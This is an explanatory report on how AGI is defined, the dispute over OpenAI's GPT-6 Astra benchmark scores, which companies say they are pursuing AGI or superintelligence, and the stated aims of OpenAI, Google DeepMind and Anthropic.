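# Companies pursuing artificial general intelligence, and expert views on its benefits and dangers

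## What do companies and researchers mean by artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning, programming and working out how an unfamiliar thing behaves. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess program that can beat every human player but is useless for anything else. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and several rivals say they are building the same thing or something more powerful. Some of these companies' leaders also say that this technology could kill or disempower humanity.

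Companies and researchers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean different things, which makes their hopes and fears hard to compare. In *Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) guessed that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 may agree about the technology and differ only in how they define AGI.

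### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud introduced the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technologies. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Morris and colleagues, who trace this history, see no need for the comparison with the brain. They would judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it, because current AI systems perform well without learning the way people do.

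Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel spread the term among computer scientists in about 2001 or 2002. They used it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, without specifying which tasks or which people. The term was partly meant to rally support for the idea. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase". He and his colleagues expected machines to surpass the human level, which Goertzel calls an arbitrary point.

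The "general" in AGI originally referred to breadth, which is separate from skill. A pocket calculator has superhuman skill in one narrow area. The early large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which learns by predicting the next word of a text) could handle a broad range of tasks, though clumsily. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University concluded in 2023 that such models were already AGI. Few companies apply the term so readily today, and Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people now use it to mean something far above human ability.

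### Work of economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes tools that a person has to steer, and "outperform" excludes systems that only match humans, but "most" allows for a system that cannot do a good deal of this work.

This definition is attractive because people already put prices on work, which provides a way to measure a machine's abilities. Morris and colleagues point out that this measure leaves out artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which most people consider part of intelligence but whose economic value is hard to pin down. A capable machine also produces no economic value until it is used, and laws or customs may prevent its use.

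OpenAI's charter also leaves unclear whether AGI must be able to do physical labour. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so the definition, read strictly, would require robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The definition also sets no limit on price, so a system that outperformed accountants but cost $10,000 an hour would meet it without threatening their jobs. Nor does it require learning on the job, although most office workers need to remember what they learned the day before.

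### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues wanted to replace the single threshold for AGI with a scale, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (whether it handles one clearly defined job or a wide range). Their scale has five levels above a level zero for software with no AI.

| Level | Performance compared with people | General systems at this level, late 2023 |
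|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. To reach the Expert level in translation from Japanese, a system must do at least as well as 90% of people who can translate from Japanese, which is far harder than matching 90% of the general population. A general system must also perform what the paper calls metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or asking for help when needed. It does not need a body, and it can qualify without being deployed if it is shown to be capable of the tasks.

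The scale is useful for comparing other people's definitions of AGI, which can differ by three levels. Morris and colleagues place the large language models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called AGI at Emerging, Legg's older definition at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso.

The scale also leaves out cost and physical work. It treats breadth crudely, classing every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), proposed five levels of generality instead. The larger practical problem is that placing a system on the scale with confidence would require a standard set of tests covering the whole range of tasks, and no such set existed when Morris and colleagues published the scale.

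*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The worst gap was in long-term memory, because the models had broad knowledge but could not store what they had just learned. Learning on the job requires this ability, and OpenAI's charter does not mention it.

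### Every task, better and more cheaply

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used the same core sentence, so answers from different years are comparable.

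The HLMI definition sets a much higher bar than the charter's. "Every task" includes bricklaying and surgery, and "more cheaply" adds cost, which the other definitions omit. Because the definition covers every task, it isn't met until machines can do the hardest one. Machines could do 95% of jobs, with all the upheaval that would bring, and still fall short of HLMI. The definition also concerns feasibility, so it could be met decades before most employers changed anything. The same surveys include a separate question about full automation of labour, the point at which every occupation could run without people.

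An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used the label HLMI for something easier. It asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The words "most" and "typical" make that milestone closer to a Competent AGI than to the HLMI of the later surveys.

### Superintelligence, transformative AI and existential catastrophe

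Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, whereas AGI only matches people. The definition that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni gave researchers, reproduced in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), specifically includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Companies don't always keep to this distinction. Meta's annual report defines superintelligence simply as AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to Caporal in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoids the word AGI and prefers "powerful AI".

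Many people expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI because AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do the next round of research. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term does not specify what the AI must be able to do, so a collection of narrow systems might qualify without any of them being AGI. An AGI might not qualify if it cost too much to run or if governments tightly restricted its use.

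A catastrophe is a disaster on a very large scale, such as an engineered epidemic that kills tens of millions of people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a loss of human control or potential that is equally severe and permanent. The difference is permanence, since the survivors of a terrible epidemic can rebuild. If people lived on in reasonable comfort but could never again decide their own future, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died. A person can therefore consistently think that AI will probably cause a catastrophe and very probably will not cause an existential one.

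### GPT-6 Astra and the dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X.

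Much of the excitement came from one test, ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize runs. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the aim and then reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

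The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, a bare interface identical for every company's model. In this harness, Astra kept only its written notes from one move to the next. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long session so the model can keep using it.

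Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every reasoning effort setting, including none, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on the setting. It seems to have scored lower with the Standard harness mostly because it lost its earlier thinking. OpenAI had made a similar point about its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

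The 99.9% score is a fair measure of what Astra can do with the harness its maker provides. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models, and it is still far above the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol on a like-for-like basis. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared 99.9% with 7.8% even though the two results came from different harnesses.

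The published evidence does not show that Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and 40.9% on its internal data science tasks. The paper's tables include no scores for human workers, so they don't show whether Astra does better or worse than people at these tasks.

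Astra does better on the Google DeepMind scale. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. These results are Expert level or higher, but in only one field. The games are evidence of breadth, since Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The label "Competent AGI" is defensible but unproven. The research firm Forrester also applies it to Astra in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but its standard is looser, requiring only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester acknowledges that Astra does not retain what it learns after a session ends.

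Astra is not HLMI, because it cannot lay bricks and is not always cheaper than people. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for roughly 2,000 human attempts.

Huang could say that AGI had arrived because he did not define it, and on a lenient definition he was right. He had made the same claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a test of whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that this was already possible, adding that Fridman had not said the value must last forever (Fortune, 2026). Huang also has a financial interest in making such claims, because Nvidia sells AI chips. His September post mentioned that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Roytburg (2026) in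 *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Caporal found no claim about AGI in any of Nvidia's 15 annual and quarterly reports since 2023, where a careless statement can have legal consequences.

Under ARC Prize's demanding definition, an AGI can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Astra matched people's efficiency in the games. But the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It therefore called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

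Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, went further, replying to Huang that the post contained "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports. Marcus takes general intelligence to mean flexibility and reliability in the real world. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with two co-authors before Astra appeared, argues that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of either. No purely digital system can pass one of the tests he proposed in 2022, which was to cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen. Forrester accuses him of changing his standard, because he helped to write a definition of AGI and then turned to a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence. The complaint has some force, but it doesn't excuse Huang, who had set no standard for AGI.

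Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

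## Which companies say they are building AGI?

The simplest way to tell whether a company is trying to build AGI is to check whether it has said so. It doesn't have to use the term "AGI", so Anthropic's "powerful AI" counts, but it has to present the technology as its own aim. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, said in June 2025 that AGI was possible shortly after 2030. That doesn't count because it is a forecast, and people with no plans to build AGI make similar ones. Descriptions by outsiders don't count either. Kulp (2025), writing about a safety report card for eight AI companies, described many of them as "explicitly chasing superintelligence", but the phrase is the journalist's own.

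A list based on companies' own statements will miss those that keep quiet about building AGI and include some that exaggerate. Researchers ran into both problems when they tried to count the world's AGI projects.

### The censuses of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects across 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 across 37 countries.

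Both censuses relied on published material. The researchers went through the field's journal and conference proceedings, searched the web and followed up the names they found. In 2020 they also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and took suggestions from readers of the first census. They counted a project as active if it had shown any sign of activity in the previous three years, such as a paper or a blog post, so one that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted in 2020.

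Fitzgerald and colleagues included projects that were working towards human-level AI even if they did not use the term AGI. They were stricter about projects that did only deep learning, the technique behind today's large language models, in which a large network of simple units learns from data. These projects had to say explicitly that they were trying to build AGI, because so many groups already used deep learning that including them all would have overwhelmed the census.

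The count rose from 45 to 72 mostly because the search was wider. Of the 72 projects, 39 were new to the census, and new search methods found 26 of those: 14 on Crunchbase, 11 on GitHub and one from a reader. Of the 39, 24 had already been active in 2017. Adding these 24 and one other project that had since stopped to the original 45 gives a corrected total of 70 projects in 36 countries for 2017, so the field grew by two projects in three years. It may have grown slightly more, because six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence at the time, and a similar number may have had none in 2020.

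The researchers sorted the 72 projects by type of institution, country, size, openness of code, military connections, attention to safety and stated goals. For-profit companies ran 45 of the projects, but only three of the 72 had a stated goal of making money. Of the corporate projects, 26 had a stated goal of benefiting humanity.

This is partly because Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only explicit statements by the project or its team, so a company could market AGI as a business product without being recorded as seeking profit. They warn that the true number of profit-seeking projects may be larger, although three companies (GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM) explicitly rejected profit as a goal. A company has an obvious reason to talk about curing disease before returns to shareholders, so its stated goals show how it wants to be seen but are weak evidence of its motives.

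Another 39 projects described themselves with words such as "AGI" or "superintelligence" but showed little or no sign of working on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded these from their count of 72 and suspected that some were using the terms to attract attention.

### The field since 2020

Most AGI projects in 2020 were small. The researchers rated 53 of the 72 as small or small-to-medium, which means roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer, and the smallest were one person's hobby. They rated only four as large, with about 50 staff or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic projects based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

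Several of today's best-known AGI companies did not exist when the researchers counted AGI projects in 2020. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek date from 2023, and Safe Superintelligence from 2024. Some large technology companies have also changed course. The researchers looked carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon and Apple and found none, but Alibaba now names superintelligence as its goal. The researchers also had to limit which deep learning projects they included to keep the list manageable, and nearly all the leading companies rely on deep learning.

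The following companies pass the test. Each date belongs to one clear statement, which is not always the company's first.

| Company | Words used for the aim | Date | Type of firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "AGI" | 2018 | Public benefit corporation |
| Google DeepMind | "AGI" | April 2025 | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Anthropic | "powerful AI" | October 2024 | Public benefit corporation |
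| Meta | "personal superintelligence" | July 2025 | Listed company |
| Microsoft AI | "humanist superintelligence" | November 2025 | Part of Microsoft, a listed company |
| xAI | "a good AGI" | July 2023 | Part of SpaceX, a listed company |
| Safe Superintelligence | "safe superintelligence" | June 2024 | Research start-up |
| DeepSeek | "AGI" | July 2024 | Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund |
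| Alibaba | "artificial superintelligence" | September 2025 | Listed Chinese company |
| SingularityNET | "AGI" | 2020 | Part company, part non-profit |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

The statements vary in weight. OpenAI's comes from its charter and Meta's from an earnings release filed with the US securities regulator. Others are remarks by company leaders. Musk spoke of "a good AGI" when he launched xAI, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said in an interview that AGI was the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu set out his goal in a conference speech. Anthropic is the hardest to classify, since it tends to talk more about making powerful AI safe than about wanting to build it. It belongs on the list because it trains some of the world's most capable models and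 expects their successors to be powerful AI.

OpenAI and Microsoft have not dropped the aim of building AGI, but both have now described circumstances in which they say they would. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather build no superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said in the same week that nobody should build a system that cannot be reliably aligned with human goals.

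**Start-ups.** Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case in the table because it announced that superintelligence would be its only product. Other new laboratories have raised large sums for aims that sound narrower. Discovery Loop, co-founded by former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, wants AI that can solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. Flapping Airplanes wants systems that need less data and cost less to train and run, according to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*. The table omits both companies because these descriptions don't amount to a claim to be building AGI.

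A company could get a long way towards AGI through recursive self-improvement without ever using the term, so a test based on what companies say they are building can miss such work. Discovery Loop, for example, says that it has run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents worked on improving its models and infrastructure. That is at least a step towards recursive self-improvement.

The 2020 census found five projects based in China, including Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab. This may be an undercount, as the researchers searched mainly in English. China was also a partner in four projects led from elsewhere, and the United States was involved in six of these nine projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the two countries' relationship looked more cooperative than competitive. They also found no sign in public records that any government was pursuing AGI for major strategic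 purposes, though these records would not have revealed a secret programme.

**Older projects.** Ben Goertzel led two projects in the 2020 census, OpenCog and SingularityNET, which used OpenCog's technology. SingularityNET's stated goals included the welfare of people, animals, ecosystems and advanced beings that might not be human. Many of the census's other small projects came from universities, such as NARS at Temple University and AERA at Reykjavik University. Cyc, a company project in Texas, had been running since 1984. These groups used "AGI" when it was unfashionable, and they have as good a claim to the term as anyone. But each had only a handful of staff, and several depended on one senior academic. A dozen of the 45 projects in the first census had become inactive by 2020, some because their leader had retired or moved on.

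### AGI in securities filings

Companies listed in the United States must report regularly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Caporal, writing for The Motley Fool, which sells investment advice, found that 29 companies mentioned AGI in these filings between January 2023 and October 14, 2026. Of these, 21 first did so after June 2025. Two companies mentioned AGI in the second quarter of 2025, and 11 did in the same quarter of 2026.

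The count covers five terms: "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "superintelligent" and "artificial superintelligence". A mention counts only if the company is discussing its own risks, products, strategy, spending, investments or contracts. This should exclude passing remarks about the industry, but companies can still qualify by repeating someone else's words. Amazon and the chipmaker AMD are on the list because each filed a press release containing OpenAI's standard description of its mission. Nvidia is on it because it quoted the chairman of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company.

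Companies still rarely mention AGI in their most formal documents. Of the 515 companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indexes, 437 mentioned AI in annual reports filed in 2026, but only Meta used AGI language. Meta said that it was hard to predict when superintelligence might arrive and that the company was investing now. Some smaller companies have also used AGI language in annual or quarterly reports, but 20 of the 29 smaller companies that used it did so only in press releases or in documents offering shares or other securities for sale. Companies write press releases and offering documents partly to attract investors, which may be why 14 companies presented AGI as an opportunity and only six as a risk.

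The filings are a poor guide to who is building AGI. The count includes the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike but not Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. The Motley Fool also has a reason to present a small number as the start of a trend, since its readers are investors who want to spot trends early. The count is more useful as evidence that companies now want to mention AGI to investors. Fitzgerald and colleagues noticed the same thing among obscure start-ups in 2020.

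### Money and staff

Investors now put far more money into new AI laboratories than most of the projects in the 2020 census could have expected to raise. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) places Mirendil among the best-funded newcomers to frontier AI research. The company raised $200 million when it launched in June 2026 and $1 billion in November. Discovery Loop, which has 43 staff, raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, or about $28 million per employee.

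Based on staff numbers alone, Discovery Loop would have been in the census's medium-to-large band, which contained only two projects in 2020. Headcount was a reasonable measure of an AGI project when salaries were its main cost, but it is much less useful for a company that may spend most of its money on computing. Suleyman believes a further thousandfold increase in computing is already foreseeable.

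The established companies are much larger. OpenAI was reportedly raising $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That valuation is investors' estimate of what the whole company is worth, including its income from ChatGPT and business customers, not a budget for AGI.

Capital spending, the money that companies put into data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment, is also hard to attribute to AGI. A company can use the same data centre to train a new model at night and to answer customers' questions, choose advertisements or run another company's software during the day. Even a company that published separate figures for each use would struggle to work out how much went towards AGI, because a model that it sells today may also be a step towards AGI. Of the 29 companies in the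 Motley Fool's count, only Meta links AGI language to its spending, in a note that discusses superintelligence. The large technology companies' total spending on AI is therefore a very loose upper limit on their spending on AGI. The real figure depends on how much of the equipment they would have bought anyway to serve their existing customers.

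## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic say they want?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say they want AI at or above the human level to benefit everyone. They differ more on who should control it and on what would make them stop building it. OpenAI has published its aims in a series of documents since 2015, so anyone can check what it has added and dropped. Anthropic's fullest statements are essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Google DeepMind's clearest recent statements are interviews with its co-founder Demis Hassabis, which commit the company to much less than a charter would.

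### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research company with a vaguer goal than building AGI. OpenAI (2015) wanted to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, and thought it could focus on this better if it didn't have to make a financial return. But in a passage quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly (2015), the founders expected researchers to keep reducing AI's limits until, in the extreme case, it matched people on virtually every intellectual task. They found it equally hard to imagine how much good or damage such a system could do.

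OpenAI's founders also wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the press release with those words on the day it came out, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted them a day later. The copy on OpenAI's website no longer includes the word "safely" and reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". This may just be careless editing, and OpenAI's later documents do limit how people can use its AI. But the change removes safety as a limit on how widely OpenAI would share AI.

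In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed itself to trying to build safe and beneficial AGI, but said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. It thought policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough to deal with AGI's effects on society, so it had to be at the cutting edge of what AI can do.

In 2015 the founders had presented not needing to make a financial return as an advantage, but in its later charter OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources". It therefore promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers, and declared that its primary fiduciary duty (a duty to put someone else's interests first) was to humanity. It said it would use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and would avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also expected to publish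 less of its research in future, for safety and security reasons.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The two sides would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

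This is a generous promise, but OpenAI could easily avoid having to keep it. The charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or name anyone outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies. It also doesn't explain how to estimate a competitor's chance of success, which is difficult when companies keep their best research secret. The promise also lapses if OpenAI believes it is ahead.

By 2023 OpenAI was using a different definition of AGI. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention autonomy or economic value. A system that gave brilliant advice but never acted on its own could meet this definition without meeting the charter's.

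OpenAI's charter had promised to spread the benefits of AGI, and in its 2023 plan the company also wanted people to share access to AGI and its governance. The world's institutions would agree on very wide limits on how people may use AI, and individual users would make their own choices within them. OpenAI also called for public consultation on major decisions, but in the meantime it offered only to "run experiments" in gathering outside views.

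OpenAI did not think it possible or desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever. It preferred to release gradually stronger models, so that people and governments could adjust to each one before the next. It said it would operate as if the risks were existential, and would change its release plans significantly if the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits. It wanted AI companies to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It thought the most advanced projects might eventually also need outside review before training a model, and an agreement to limit how fast they increased their computing power. OpenAI didn't attach a date or a measurable threshold to any of these proposals.

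### What OpenAI added and dropped in 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated April 26, lists five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. OpenAI (2026) repeated them in its public policy agenda in June. The company's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but Altman did not define AGI and used the abbreviation only twice, compared with 12 times in the charter.

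Altman was more concerned with who would hold power. He described two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and another in which power is decentralised among people. He wanted to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. In a post on his blog that month, which Euronews (2026) reported, he compared AGI to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wrote that it "makes people do crazy things" and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

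This is close to the founders' hope in 2015 that AI would extend individual wills, but Altman argued that OpenAI now needs to buy huge amounts of computing power and build data centres around the world to make AI cheap enough for everyone. He thought governments might need new economic models so that everybody shares in the wealth. He also wanted the key decisions about AI to be settled through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone. This wording still leaves the labs some say, and Altman did not specify which democratic bodies would make which decisions.

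The promise to assist a rival does not appear in the 2026 principles. Altman didn't withdraw it, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so Euronews went a little too far in reporting that OpenAI had decided it would no longer step aside. But Altman said in the principles that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why they change, and he did not explain why he had left out the charter's best-known commitment. He also left out the independent audits and the limits on computing growth that OpenAI had proposed in 2023.

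In place of the old promise, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, because OpenAI would carry on once the problem was solved instead of giving up its own attempt to build AGI and helping a competitor, as the charter had promised.

Altman also seemed more relaxed about releasing models than OpenAI had once been. He recalled that the company had been nervous about publishing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has them can run it. He called that worry obviously misplaced in retrospect. He still wanted OpenAI to err on the side of caution when it was uncertain and to relax its restrictions as evidence came in. He could also imagine times when it would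 have to give users less freedom for safety reasons.

In its essay of November 30, 2026, OpenAI added the condition that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they continue past each of a series of capability thresholds. It wants this to be a standard for the whole industry.

OpenAI has been much vaguer about timing. Its charter calls the timeline to AGI uncertain, and neither its 2023 plan nor its April 2026 principles include a date. Greg Brockman said in September that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he described this as a personal belief.

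### Google DeepMind

Hassabis wanted to build AI mainly to use it for science. In Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a Wall Street Journal profile from October 2026, he sums up DeepMind's founding plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." The plan also included understanding the mind, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents as a goal. He would use AGI first on physics, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AI to discover drugs.

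Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. This definition is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter in one way, because it excludes a system that lacks even a few human abilities. But it is also more lenient, since the system only has to match people, not outperform them.

His proposed test is harder than that definition suggests. He would train a system only on what people knew before a certain year and see whether it could make Einstein's discoveries. Reports differ on the details. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a system with knowledge up to 1901 that would have to reach Einstein's 1905 results, while The Free Press Journal describes one with knowledge up to 1911 that would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost everyone would fail either version, which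 is odd for a test of human-level AI. Hassabis could reply that Einstein had a human brain, so the full range of the brain's abilities includes what Einstein did. The test would also be awkward to run, because someone would have to keep all later physics out of the training data.

In ten months, Hassabis brought the late end of his AGI forecast forward by about six years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and by October he expected it within two to three years, or in about 2028 or 2029. The Free Press Journal cautions that outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures, so how his forecast changed is less certain than what he forecasts now.

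There are two reasons not to read too much into the change. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. In August 2026, he also gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His forecast is informed, but it isn't a company plan to deliver AGI by a set date.

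In April 2026 he said that AI systems still could not learn continuously from experience, lost track of information in long tasks and made basic mistakes in reasoning. The first two problems are much the same as the weakness Hendrycks and colleagues found when they tested GPT-5. If these problems turn out to be hard to solve, his predicted dates will be too early.

Hassabis defines winning the race as helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely and for everyone's benefit. This goal is as broad as OpenAI's mission, and he has been less specific about who should make the decisions. The Free Press Journal quotes him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and reports that he opposes writing rules before people understand the technology better. It finds this hard to reconcile with his warning in Dublin the week before that the industry was heading for a serious security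 incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. The two positions are compatible if he wants higher standards now and detailed laws later, but two years is little time to gain a better understanding of AI.

Hassabis supported Amodei's September call to slow down AI development, according to Alberto's commentary on the proposal, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His support does not commit Google DeepMind to stopping at any particular point.

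### Anthropic and "powerful AI"

Anthropic says its mission is to ensure that the world makes the transition through transformative AI safely. Unlike OpenAI's mission, this does not depend on a particular kind of system, and Anthropic could in principle fulfil it without building anything. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the transition as an inevitable rite of passage for humanity. He expects others to build the technology anyway, so he wants Anthropic to build it too and show that it can be done carefully.

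Amodei dislikes the term AGI. In a footnote, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, calls it imprecise and says that it has gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". His essay from October 2024 describes powerful AI as a model, probably similar in form to today's large language models, with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
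- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it asks for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
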